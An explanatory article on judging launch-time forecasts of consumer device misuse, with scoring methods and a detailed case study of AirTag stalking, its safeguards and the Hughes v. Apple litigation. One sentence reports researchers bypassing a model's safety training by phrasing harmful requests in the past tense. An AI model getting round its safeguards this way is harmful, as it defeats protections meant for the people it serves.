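# How well misuse of consumer AI devices can be forecast at launch

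## What would count as a correct forecast of misuse?

A forecast of misuse is a statement, made before or soon after a product goes on sale, about how people will use it to harm others. Manufacturers make these forecasts when they review a design, regulators when they write guidance, and campaigners and journalists when they warn the public. People have made such forecasts about tracking tags, camera phones, drones, smart home devices, camera glasses, and AI systems that generate text and images. Most of these products have been in use long enough to compare the forecasts with what happened.

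Comparing forecasts with later misuse requires rules, because a forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another. A reviewer of Apple's AirTag, a small tag for finding lost belongings, could correctly predict that people would use it for stalking but misjudge whether its alerts would stop them.

### Terms

A dual-use device is a product sold for ordinary purposes that can also be used to harm people. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of how Android phones resist stalkerware (apps for secretly monitoring someone), applies the same idea to software. A "find my phone" app helps its owner recover a lost handset, but it can also help a partner track the owner. This harm is hard to design out because the offender wants the same function as the ordinary customer.

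Misuse here means deliberate harmful use by a person. The scientific review *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes malicious use, which is intentional harm, from malfunction, which is a failure to work as the developer or user intended. A battery that catches fire is therefore outside the subject, and so is a maker's sale of its customers' location data, however harmful.

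The EU's AI Act defines misuse more broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, which includes confused or careless use as well as malicious use. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Anyone who scores a maker's assessment written to this standard has to exclude the entries about careless use first, or the maker will get credit for predicting something other than malicious use.

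A bystander is a person affected by a device who neither bought it nor agreed to its use. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to spend money on preventing them. For example, the victim of a sexual image made without consent suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not. Misuse that affects bystanders is also harder to count than buyers' dissatisfaction, which shows up in returns and reviews. Someone who was secretly filmed may never find out, let alone learn which device was used.

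A launch forecast is any statement about future misuse that anyone makes before a product's release or within about a month after it. The one-month limit is a convention. A longer window would include statements from people who had already seen the first cases and were reporting them as predictions.

### Who makes launch forecasts

A device's maker is usually the best-informed forecaster of its misuse, and its staff can still change the design. But its forecasts are usually the least visible, because internal reviews seldom reach the public. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but disclose only part of this information. Governments have begun to push makers towards forecasting. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's controls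 as requiring providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. The American approach was voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, offers developers a set of best practices in its draft *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which was open for comment until March 2025.

A maker's public silence about a misuse is poor evidence that the maker failed to foresee it. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) observes that people can easily use apps for tracking children or employees to secretly monitor a partner, and reports some indications that the developers know about this and condone it. Anyone assessing a launch afterward can score only the forecasts that the maker published or that later leaked, and the maker may have foreseen more than those show.

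Outside testers are another group. They usually use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system cause harm so that the maker can fix the weakness. Regulators tend to write about whole classes of product. Campaigners often work with victims and know how offenders behave. Journalists may have a review unit for a few days, and academics often publish too late for the launch window. Incentives also differ. A company loses sales if it dwells on harms that never come, whereas a campaigner probably regrets missing a serious harm more than raising a false alarm. Makers will therefore probably list fewer harms than campaigners, even if both understand the device equally well.

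### The five components of a forecast

A forecast of misuse can be right or wrong about the kind of harm, who does it to whom, how much of it there will be, when it will happen, and whether the safeguards will work. A single score for the whole forecast doesn't show which of these parts were right.

The kind of harm is the easiest part of a forecast to confirm, since one well-documented case is enough. It is also the easiest to get right by being general. For example, "people will use this to invade privacy" applies to nearly every device with a sensor.

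Naming the offender and the victim is harder than naming the kind of harm, but more useful to a designer, because a forecaster who pictures the wrong offender is likely to recommend the wrong safeguard. For example, two forecasts might both predict secret tracking, one by burglars who follow strangers home and the other by husbands who follow their wives. A password may stop the burglar, but it does little against a husband who knows it, pays the phone bill or set up the device.

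Estimating the scale of a harm requires different evidence from showing that the harm is possible. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how companies test AI products, recommends that evaluators state whether a measurement supports the discovery of a risk, an estimate of how common it is, or something else. Testers who find a way to abuse a product in the laboratory learn that the abuse is possible, but not whether ten people or ten thousand will do it. Scale also includes severity, and the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

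Marginal risk also complicates forecasts of scale. Bengio and colleagues use the term for how far a release increases risk beyond what existing technologies already pose. If a man uses a new product to stalk his former wife but would otherwise have used an older gadget, he adds one case to the product's record and perhaps nothing to the total amount of stalking. Any estimate naturally starts with the base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Choosing comparable cases takes judgement, and two honest forecasters may choose differently.

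Timing can be measured as lead time, the interval between a warning and the first documented cases at scale. If a campaigner warns of a harm in March and police forces are recording it routinely by November of the following year, the lead time is 20 months. The figure depends on what counts as "at scale", so the scorer should set that threshold before looking at the cases. Lead time matters because the maker needs time to act, and even an accurate warning may change nothing if it comes only two weeks ahead.

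Safeguards are features or rules meant to prevent or reveal misuse, such as a light that shows a camera is recording. Makers who say little about misuse in general often make confident forecasts about their safeguards. "The light will let people know" is a prediction about how offenders and bystanders will behave, so it belongs in the record with the warnings. Testing before release can only partly show whether such a prediction is right. Bengio and colleagues write that this testing cannot anticipate every way an AI system will fail, and cite researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

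### Scoring a list of harms

Many launch forecasts list things that could go wrong, without numbers. Recall and precision, two measures used to test classifiers, suit these lists. Recall is the share of the harms that occurred that the forecaster had listed, and precision is the share of the listed harms that occurred.

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{harms named that occurred}}{\text{all harms that occurred}}$$

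$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{harms named that occurred}}{\text{all harms named}}$$

Recall and precision can differ widely for the same forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker publishes a list of 20 possible harms at launch. Over the next three years, six major harms occur, five of which were on the list. Recall is 5/6, or 83%, and precision is 5/20, or 25%. The maker could truthfully say that it foresaw five of the six major harms, but a critic could correctly object that three-quarters of the harms it listed did not occur on a serious scale.

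Suppose a rival publishes a list of 200 harms, everything its staff could think of, and the list includes all six major harms. Its recall is perfect, but its precision is only 3%. A product team that can afford to work on five problems would learn almost nothing from the longer list about which five to choose. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) applies the same measures to software that predicts risky behaviour by AI systems, and notes that high recall can go with low precision when the predictor flags many harmless cases. Conversely, a reviewer who names only three of the six harms has perfect precision but misses half of them.

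Ordinary accuracy, the share of all judgements that were correct, does not show whether a forecast of misuse was good. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* explains that when most cases are harmless, a predictor can miss much of the real risk and still look accurate. For consumer devices, accuracy cannot even be calculated, because nobody can count the harms that no one predicted and that never happened.

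Both measures also depend on how finely the scorer divides the harms and which harms the scorer counts as major. If the maker in the example had merged its entries on stalking, voyeurism and blackmail into a single entry called "surveillance", that entry might match three of the six major harms, and the list would look more accurate even though it was vaguer. One possible threshold for a major harm is the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights. But that definition concerns AI systems and single events, and would have to be broadened to cover thousands of small intrusions that are serious only in total.

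The scorer must also judge a list only on the harms within its stated scope. *AI Mismatches* (2025) presents a method for spotting risky AI ideas before anyone builds them, by comparing the performance a task needs with the performance a model can realistically give. The paper explicitly excludes harms from misuse, giving abuse between intimate partners as an example, so it would be unfair to count stalking as a harm it failed to forecast.

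Recall can be calculated separately for some of the components. In the invented example, the maker named the kind of harm in 5 of 6 cases. If it had also anticipated the right offender and victim in only 2 of those, its recall for all three together would be 2/6, or 33%. A launch review that identified unwanted tracking may therefore score much lower when it is also judged on who would track whom.

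### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who attaches a probability to each harm gives the reader more to act on and gives the scorer more to check. The standard score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster stated and what happened. For events that either happen or do not, the version in common use today is

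$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of statements, $p_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. Brier's original formula counts the "yes" and the "no" side of each forecast separately, so its values are twice as large.

The following three statements are about an imaginary pocket voice recorder, and all the numbers are invented. Each has a deadline of one year after launch.

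| Statement | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court convicts someone of secretly recording a partner with the device | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Police record at least 100 cases of blackmail with its recordings | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| Someone publishes a working way to switch off its recording light | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.29, so the Brier score is about 0.10. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who called the conviction certain and the other two events impossible would have been right about two of the three but scored 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

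Brier chose that penalty so that the scoring system would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. Someone who believes 60% and says 60% can expect a score of 0.24. Saying 100% to sound authoritative raises the expected score to 0.40.

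A score means little without a comparison, which is usually the base rate. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, against 0.42 for the best constant forecast, a 30% chance of rain every time. Brier advised forecasters with no skill at telling one day from another to state the long-run frequency. For devices, the base rate is how often similar statements came true for earlier products. If that rate were 60% for the voice recorder, forecasting 60% for all three statements would have scored 0.23, and the imaginary forecaster's 0.10 would be an improvement. But three statements are far too few to rule out luck, and launches are less frequent than weather forecasts, which can be made every six hours.

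### What distorts the score

Hindsight can bias the scorer before any counting starts, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious. A scorer who knows that a device became a stalker's tool will read a stray sentence in an old review as a clear warning. The same scorer will search the archives for predictions of stalking but probably not for predictions of harms that never occurred, which inflates recall and hides false alarms. A workable remedy is to collect every launch statement first, have someone who has not seen the outcomes classify them, and only then look at the records of misuse.

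Vague wording makes scoring harder still, because no event could refute "the device could be abused". The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather-forecasting specialists, sets out different methods for checking worded, yes/no and probability forecasts. A worded warning about a gadget can't receive a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, unless someone assigns it a probability the writer never gave. At most, a scorer can turn the warning into a yes/no prediction, and should record how much interpretation that took. If two critics are equally well informed, the one who writes more precisely is easier to prove wrong, so a careless scoring system would reward the vaguer one.

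Some harms go unrecorded, which can make a forecast's scores too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues report that cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited. Incident databases have the same gap because they collect only reported cases. In the example of the list of 20 harms, a seventh major harm might have happened without anyone reporting it. If that harm was missing from the list, the maker's true recall is 5/7, or 71%, and the published 83% is too high. If it was on the list, the scorer has counted a correct warning as a false alarm, and the true recall is 6/7, or 86%, with a precision of 6/20, or 30%.

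Even a complete count of cases doesn't show how common misuse is unless we know how many people own the device. Three hundred reports is 3 in 10,000 if there are one million owners, but 1 in 100,000 if there are 30 million, so the same count could support different forecasts. The maker generally knows how many units it has sold and how many are still active, but outsiders often have to guess. Reports also rise when newspapers cover a subject, whether or not the harm itself has increased.

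A forecast is hardest to score when it leads people to prevent the misuse it predicted. If a campaigner predicts stalking, the maker adds an alert, and stalking stays rare, simply comparing the forecast with the outcome would make the warning look like a false alarm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new technologies, raises the same difficulty about two scientific scares, one over early experiments in recombinant DNA and the other over particle colliders that some experts feared might set off a catastrophe. Experts assessed the dangers, the research went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. The article concludes that one can read these episodes as responsible risk management or as luck, and that the outcome alone doesn't show which reading is right.

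When a maker adds a safeguard to a consumer device and the predicted misuse doesn't occur, it is sometimes still possible to test the forecast. The forecaster can state the prediction conditionally ("if it ships without an alert, then..."), and a scorer can look for cases where the condition held, such as a competing product without the safeguard, an older version, or a country where the maker turned the safeguard on later. If no such comparison exists, the warning should be recorded as "unresolved". The maker should not automatically get credit for prevention, since it can claim after any year with little misuse that its precautions were the reason.

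### The Collingridge dilemma

An older argument about technology in general also applies to forecasting misuse at launch. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge named two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects: people must know that it has or will have them, and they must still be able to change it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument that a technology is easy to change early on, but too little is then known about its effects to justify the change. By the time the effects are plain, other technologies, businesses and habits have grown up around it and make it hard to change. Collingridge's summary, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the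 car, whose design would have been simple to alter in 1908, when it was impossible to foresee the air pollution and the lead in petrol.

Taken literally, this would make launch forecasting pointless. Collingridge himself had little faith in early prediction and advised people to make decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he also thought that the scientific experts who usually supply predictions tended to be unduly optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned them. The same criticism applies readily to a maker's internal review.

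Croy objects that the advice to stay flexible depends on the foresight it was supposed to replace. To decide how much to spend on monitoring for errors and being able to reverse them, a company needs some idea of how likely and how serious those errors will be. Croy also doubts that ignorance is ever as complete as the 1908 example suggests. An observer in 1990 could say a good deal about the consequences of electric cars, because petrol cars had already been on the road for decades. Predictions can be more or less reliable, and how reliable they can be for a given technology is an empirical question. Collingridge may have allowed for this. Genus and Stirling note that, on his account, the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may concern a class of similar decisions, even when the technology at hand is still obscure, which is close to the idea of a base rate. *The Science Fiction Science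 Method* (2025) likewise treats early prediction as one of two ways out of the dilemma, the other being regulation that can adapt quickly.

How much foresight to expect depends on where the harm comes from. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed new technologies fairly well when the mechanism of harm was already familiar. A new engine, for example, still emits known gases with known effects. Societies have done worse when the harm depended on how people would respond to a versatile new product, such as the smartphone. Misuse always involves a human choice, but the motives are often old. Jealousy, theft and blackmail were familiar long before anyone sold a tracking tag, so a forecaster who starts from what offenders already do may need to know little about the technology. It is much harder to predict how many offenders will switch to the new device, and how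 soon.

At launch, Collingridge's point about timing applies differently to hardware and software. The maker has already fixed the casing, the sensors and any warning light, and changing them means a recall or a new model. It can still change the software, including the alerts and default settings that many safeguards rely on. A warning that a recording light is too easy to cover must therefore come months before release to change the first units sold. If the problem is that an alert arrives too late, a warning can still do some good a year after release.

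## Was stalking with Apple's AirTag foreseen?

Apple announced the $29 AirTag on 20 April 2021. By mid-May, domestic abuse specialists, a Washington Post reporter and a writer in Wired had warned that people would use it to stalk. They were right, but it is less clear whether they or Apple also correctly predicted who the stalkers would be, how common the stalking would be and how well the safeguards would work. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit against Apple, and some comes from researchers who tested the tags.

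### How the tag reports its position

An AirTag is about the size of a US quarter and has no internet connection of its own, so it relies on nearby Apple devices to pick up its short-range Bluetooth signal and report where they are. *AirGuard* (Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick, 2022) describes the steps. While the tag is near its owner's phone, the two stay connected. Fifteen minutes after the connection breaks, the tag starts to broadcast a public encryption key that any passing Apple device can read. The device uses the key to encrypt its own location and uploads the result to Apple's servers. The owner's phone then downloads the report and decrypts it, which Apple should not be able to do.

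An AirTag therefore uses strangers' phones to report its location, whereas a conventional tracker needs a satellite receiver and a mobile data contract. Apple turns this reporting on by default, so the network was already in place when the tag went on sale. A stalker needed only an iPhone and a cheap tag with a battery that lasts about a year.

The tag regularly changes the code it broadcasts so that outsiders cannot follow the owner by listening for it. This also makes it harder for a victim's phone to notice that one unfamiliar tag has been nearby all day. Apple and Google therefore stop the frequent changes while a tag is away from its owner, according to *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (Kumar, Raymaker and Specter, 2025). A phone that keeps detecting the same code as it moves can then warn the person carrying it.

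How well an AirTag tracks a person depends on how many phones are nearby. In *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!*, Ibrahim, Varvello and colleagues (2023) had four volunteers carry an AirTag and Samsung's SmartTag through 20 cities in six countries, along with a phone that logged their true position. Within about ten minutes, the network placed either tag within 100 metres of its true position 55% of the time. After an hour, an owner could retrace half of a volunteer's movements to within 10 metres.

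Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that precise tracking in real time is impractical, but that the delayed record is still dangerous. An hour's delay usually matters little to a stalker who wants to learn where a former partner now lives. The researchers excluded the 65% of the data recorded within 300 metres of where a volunteer slept, so that the phones of neighbours and relatives would not distort the results. The home is often what a stalker most wants to find, so the experiment may understate what a tag reveals.

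### What people said at launch

Lauren Hughes and an anonymous second plaintiff sued Apple in December 2022, and their lawyers collected many of the launch statements in the *Class Action Complaint* (Wade, Avila and colleagues, 2022). On 29 April 2021, Fast Company published comments from two staff members of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, an American organisation. Erica Olsen said that leaving an abusive partner can be one of the most dangerous times for a victim, and worried that people would use any tracking product they could. Corbin Streett thought Apple was focused on a stranger on the street and had yet to deal with "the person you come home to every day".

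On 5 May, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post described letting a colleague pretend to stalk him with an AirTag. He found the tag a cheap and effective way to stalk someone and judged Apple's countermeasures insufficient. On 13 May, Albert Fox Cahn argued in Wired that Apple should make abuse survivors and experts central to its development process.

All these statements came early enough to count as launch forecasts. In February 2022, when cases were already in the news, Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that she had been concerned before the release, as soon as she understood how the tags worked. Her memory may well be accurate, but she made the remark too late for it to count as a forecast.

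Apple's own forecast is harder to establish. At launch, Apple stressed that the tag was for tracking items, not people, and built in two main safeguards. An iPhone would alert its user when an unknown tag was moving with them, and a tag away from its owner for long enough would make a sound. On 22 April, several outlets ran headlines calling the tag "stalker-proof", some for interviews with Apple executives. The plaintiffs attribute the claim to Apple, but Apple (2023) replied in its motion to dismiss that reporters, not Apple representatives, had made it. Unless a transcript shows an executive saying it, the phrase should not count as Apple's forecast.

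Internal documents suggest that Apple expected less of its safeguards than headline writers did. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* reports that documents from the lawsuit show Apple knew its safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent" malicious use. Apple also acknowledged that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations on its unwanted-tracking policy before shipping AirTag. Plaintiffs' lawyers selected these passages, and MacRumors does not date them. The first passage was an accurate private forecast if an employee wrote it before April 2021, but if it came later, it may only describe what Apple had already seen.

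The lawyers also had good reason to quote warnings that came true. Their collection therefore can't show how many predicted dangers never materialised, so we can't estimate precision from it. Recall was probably incomplete. Heinrich and colleagues mention press reports of thieves using AirTags to find where expensive cars are parked, and car theft appears in none of the launch warnings described above.

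### How much misuse followed

Motherboard, Vice's technology site, asked American police departments for records that mentioned AirTags. Eight departments supplied 150 reports covering eight months. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police after her phone alerted her to a tag she did not own.

Later accounts made a larger claim about these records. MacRumors' *California AirTag Lawsuit Widened to Include Dozens More Stalking Cases* (2023) reported that the plaintiffs cited more than 150 US police reports when they expanded their case. *Apple faces class-action lawsuit over AirTag privacy concerns* (2024), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a lawyer's claim that at least 150 reports described people using AirTags to stalk victims. That is three times the 50 women who had received an alert, and a police report can mention an AirTag for other reasons. But the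 eight departments cover only a small part of the country, so 50 is nowhere near a national total.

A much larger figure comes from Apple's own records. According to the lawsuits MacRumors describes, Apple received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024.

Turning that into a rate requires the number of tags sold, which Apple does not publish. Kumar and colleagues provide two rough guides. Tile, which they rank second in popularity to Apple's tags, had sold more than 40 million devices by September 2021, and Tile, Apple, Samsung and Google have together sold hundreds of millions. An assumption of 50 million to 150 million AirTags by April 2024 is compatible with both, though it is still only an assumption. It gives

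$$\frac{40{,}000}{150}\approx 270 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{40{,}000}{50}=800$$

reports per million tags sold over three years, or one report for every 1,250 to 3,750 tags.

The true rate of misuse could be lower or higher than this. Some reports may concern a relative's tag in a shared car, and one person may report the same tag several times. But a victim whose phone never gave an alert may have nothing to report, and one who finds a tag may tell the police, a shelter or nobody. According to Justice Department figures in the *Class Action Complaint*, only 40% of stalking cases are reported to the police. The number of tags sold is also a crude measure of opportunity, since one offender may use several and many others are probably unused.

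Heinrich and colleagues studied potential victims through AirGuard, an app they wrote to warn Android users when a tag is following them. More than 30,000 users shared anonymised data. Over six weeks in December 2021 and January 2022, the app rated about 0.2% of these users as at high risk, meaning a tag had followed them for more than 24 hours. That is 2,000 per million users, which looks far worse than the rate per tag. However, people who install an anti-stalking app are more likely than others to have reason to worry about being followed, and the researchers could not tell how many had set off the alert on purpose to test it.

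Reports about AirTags are few compared with stalking as a whole. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite two estimates of how many Americans are stalked each year, 13.5 million and more than 6 million. Apple's 40,000 reports average about 13,000 a year, which would be roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of victims even if every report were genuine and came from the United States. But the lawyers also describe two killings in 2022, in Akron and Indianapolis, in which they say the killer had used an AirTag to follow the victim.

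### How the safeguards changed

According to Heinrich and colleagues, a tag at launch had to be away from its owner for three days before it would make a sound when moved. The plaintiffs say this 72-hour delay applied to the alert on the victim's iPhone, and later accounts of the case repeat this. Heinrich and colleagues are probably right, since they took the figure from Apple's specification for such accessories and cite experiments from 2021 in which the iPhone alert took up to several hours. The difference matters because people without an iPhone could rely only on the sound. By December 2022, Apple's stated delay for the sound was 8 to 24 hours.

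Android phones made up about 42% of the US market, according to the plaintiffs, and their users waited longest for proper protection. Heinrich and colleagues released the Android app AirGuard in August 2021, four months before Apple released its own, Tracker Detect. Apple's app searched for tags only when the user started a scan, which few people would do unless they already suspected they were being tracked. In May 2023, Apple and Google proposed a shared standard for Bluetooth trackers so that both iPhones and Android phones could detect them. Google announced automatic alerts for Android that July, 27 months after the AirTag's launch.

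Apple also changed the alerts on its own phones. In February 2022, after several people had reported that stalkers were using AirTags, it announced improvements (Gurman, 2022, *Apple to increase the privacy of AirTags after stalking reports*). These included earlier alerts, a louder sequence of tones, a warning during setup that tracking people may be a crime, and a display to guide anyone who received an alert to the hidden tag. Apple says it launched the improvements by the end of that year.

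Heinrich and colleagues tested the iPhone alert on software from December 2021, just before these changes. They put an AirTag in three places and timed the warnings from an iPhone and from a Samsung phone running AirGuard.

| Position of the tag | iPhone alert | AirGuard alert |
|---|---|---|
| Coat pocket | 1 h 45 min | 35 min |
| Backpack | 4 h 14 min | 31 min |
| Car | None | 4 h 18 min |

The iPhone had recognised the tags in the pocket and backpack early on but held back the warning. In the pocket test, the warning arrived just as the researchers got home. They suggest that Apple delayed alerts to avoid false alarms, and acknowledge that AirGuard's quicker warnings could cause more of them. But a victim who learns of the tag only on reaching home has already revealed the address. Each test was run only once, with one iPhone model, so the results don't establish a typical delay. By late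 2022, Apple estimated the delay at four to eight hours.

An alert, like the recording light on camera glasses, is useful only if the person who notices it knows what it means. One plaintiff, John Kirkman, alleges that he had to look up what an AirTag was when a warning appeared on his iPad, and that his daughter had earlier received a warning but not mentioned it because she did not understand it. Another, Hollye Humphreys, alleges that she ignored alerts for three days because she did not understand them, a problem that faster alerts alone would not have solved.

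Other companies can also weaken a safeguard after launch. In September 2026, the accessory maker ElevationLab announced a product for muting AirTags. It withdrew the product about two weeks later, after critics objected that it would help stalkers, as Mendes (2026) reported in *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns*.

### Did the alerts expose stalking that already existed?

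Apple argued in its motion that third parties acting unlawfully had caused the plaintiffs' injuries. It also said that it was the first maker of Bluetooth trackers to build in measures against unwanted tracking, and that those measures had revealed the tag in nearly every incident the plaintiffs described. This supports the broader argument that if stalkers were already using trackers that gave their victims no warning, some of the apparent wave of AirTag stalking may be abuse that would previously have gone unnoticed.

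The 50 police reports fit this argument because every one began with an alert. Without the alerts, those women might have had nothing to report, and the AirTag's record would look better. But the same selection weakens Apple's point about the plaintiffs. People who never discover a tag can't sue over it, so almost any group of plaintiffs will consist mainly of people whom a safeguard eventually warned. Police reports and complaints to Apple can't show how much stalking the AirTag added. To measure that, researchers would have to compare all stalking with trackers before and after 2021, including the cases that no alert revealed.

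Tile, which sold trackers for years before Apple did, seems the obvious comparison. To check for a hidden Tile tracker, a person must start a scan themselves. In 2023 Tile introduced an Anti-Theft Mode, which hides a customer's tags from that scan. The chief executive of its parent company, Life360, had argued that anti-stalking features were making trackers useless against theft, because a thief could find the tag and throw it away. To deter stalkers, Tile requires users of the mode to verify their identity with an official document and a photograph, and to agree to a $1 million fine if they are convicted of illegal tracking with its devices.

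Apple's approach depends on the victim finding out, whereas Tile's depends on the offender fearing punishment. Kumar and colleagues analysed Tile's system and found that people could bypass both the mode and the identity scheme. The threat of punishment also does little if nobody discovers the tag. Few reports about Tile would therefore be weak evidence of low misuse, and comparing the two companies' totals could make the one that warned more victims look worse.

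### *Hughes v. Apple*

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of the 38 plaintiffs' claims but let three Californians proceed with claims for negligence and defective design. He called whether those claims could proceed a close question, and wrote that "common sense alone" showed that harm from stalking was a foreseeable result of selling a small, affordable tracking device.

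Apple argued that the court should ask whether stalking was foreseeable despite the safeguards. Chhabria answered that this confused two issues. Whether a maker of trackers owes potential victims reasonable care depends on the general kind of harm, and whether Apple took enough care was a matter for later. He also distinguished an earlier case in which a California court found that Apple owed no such duty to the victims of drivers distracted by their iPhones. Crashes are incidental to a phone's many functions, but the AirTag's sole function is to track, and the injury comes directly from the tracking.

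The ruling therefore supports only the most general part of the forecast, that stalking would happen. Chhabria also had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage. He did look at how the safeguards had performed for individual plaintiffs, and he dismissed one man's claims partly because the safeguards seemed to have roughly worked for him.

In March 2026, Judge Chhabria refused to certify three nationwide classes of people tracked without their consent (Mealey's, *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple*, 2026). According to MacRumors, he refused because state laws differ and each incident has its own circumstances. More than 30 people have since filed their own suits. In September, a woman in Oregon sued over a tag that she says her former boyfriend taped under her car (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over 'AirTag stalking claims*, 2026).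 She alleges that all the safeguards failed and that she never received a warning (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). The 2024 ruling left open whether Apple did enough, and that question is now at issue in the individual suits.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Component | Outside critics | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Correct | Correct, since it built safeguards against stalking |
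| Offender and victim | Correct about partners and former partners | Probably too focused on strangers |
| Scale | No estimate | No published estimate |
| Timing | No date | No date |
| Safeguards | Correct that they were insufficient | Realistic in internal documents, but major revisions followed |

The five Californian plaintiffs whose claims Chhabria examined illustrate the second row. Three accused a current or former spouse, one accused a friend's former girlfriend, and one never learned who had tracked her. These cases are close to what Streett had warned about, but three of the four people accused were women, which a forecaster who pictured only husbands following wives would have missed. Five plaintiffs are not a representative sample. The evidence that Apple pictured the wrong offender is also indirect. It rests on Streett's reading of the design and Apple's later admission about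 consultation.

None of the critics quoted in the complaint gave a numerical estimate of the problem. A prediction of at least 100 reports to Apple per million tags within three years would have been easy to check, and it would have been correct for any sales figure in the assumed range.

The critics gave no dates either, but their warnings left Apple some time to respond. The New York Times described growing concern about stalking with the tags on 30 December 2021, eight months after the comments from Olsen and Streett, and the police records became public in April 2022, about 11 months after the comments. Individual victims came forward much sooner, so the lead time would be shorter if individual reports counted.

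The strongest evidence on safeguards supports the critics. Fowler judged them inadequate in early May 2021 after a test with one tag and a willing colleague, and later laboratory tests also suggested this. Apple then changed the timing of the alerts, the sound and the protection for Android users, but anyone followed before those changes had only the original protection.

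## What was predicted for camera phones, drones and smart home devices?

Camera phones, consumer drones and smart home devices have been on sale long enough that early warnings can be compared with years of later records. Most of the warnings date from a product's first years rather than its first month, so few count as launch forecasts. By then, a few cases of misuse were often known, which should have made the rest easier to predict.

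### Camera phones

Camera phones made up only 4% of mobile phone sales worldwide in 2002, according to UPI (2004), and about 6 million reached the United States in 2003. Gyms were already worried about them. The YMCA of the USA recommended a ban in June 2003, although its spokesman had heard only of concerns, not actual problems, according to the Associated Press' *Privacy, security concerns lead to camera phone bans*. Some Los Angeles health clubs also banned phones from locker rooms, fearing that secret pictures might end up online (the Los Angeles Times' *In gyms, few are smiling for the camera* describes similar bans in Hong Kong). Samsung, itself a phone maker, required employees and visitors at its research sites to tape over the lens.

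Camera phones made schools worry about their own pupils. *Camera Phones Raise Whole New Set of Privacy Issues* (Carroll, 2004) described a Montana association's advice to keep the phones out of school locker rooms. It also mentioned an Irish case in which someone photographed a partly clothed schoolgirl and sent the picture to other phones.

Techdirt's *Camera Phones Banned* (April 2003) attributed the backlash to "an initial overreaction to something new" and predicted that it would fade as people learned to recognise the devices. A spokesman for the American wireless industry told the Associated Press that cases of abuse were "few and far between", which was probably true in 2003. Alan Reiter, a wireless consultant, predicted more carefully that a ban might stop a casual voyeur, but that a determined one could buy a camera hidden in a clock, a pen or a pair of glasses.

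Japanese publishers feared that shoppers would photograph magazine pages instead of buying the magazine. They sent booksellers 30,000 warning posters in July 2003, and The Washington Times (2003) put the estimated loss at $26,000 a year for a typical shop. This was one of the few warnings about camera phones that included a figure, but there is little later record of the problem. People probably stopped needing to photograph magazines once they could read so much on their phones.

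The US Congress correctly identified the main harm. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2003* (2004) described voyeurs in locker rooms, dressing rooms and homes, pictures taken up women's skirts in public, and the further harm done when such images reached the internet. The Act, which became law in December 2004, made it a crime to secretly capture an image of someone's "private area", punishable by up to a year in prison. But it applied only on federal land and in similar places, and was meant partly as a model for the states. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to apply to "a relatively small number of offenders". That estimate covered only this narrow law, so it would be unfair to judge it against all the secret filming that followed.

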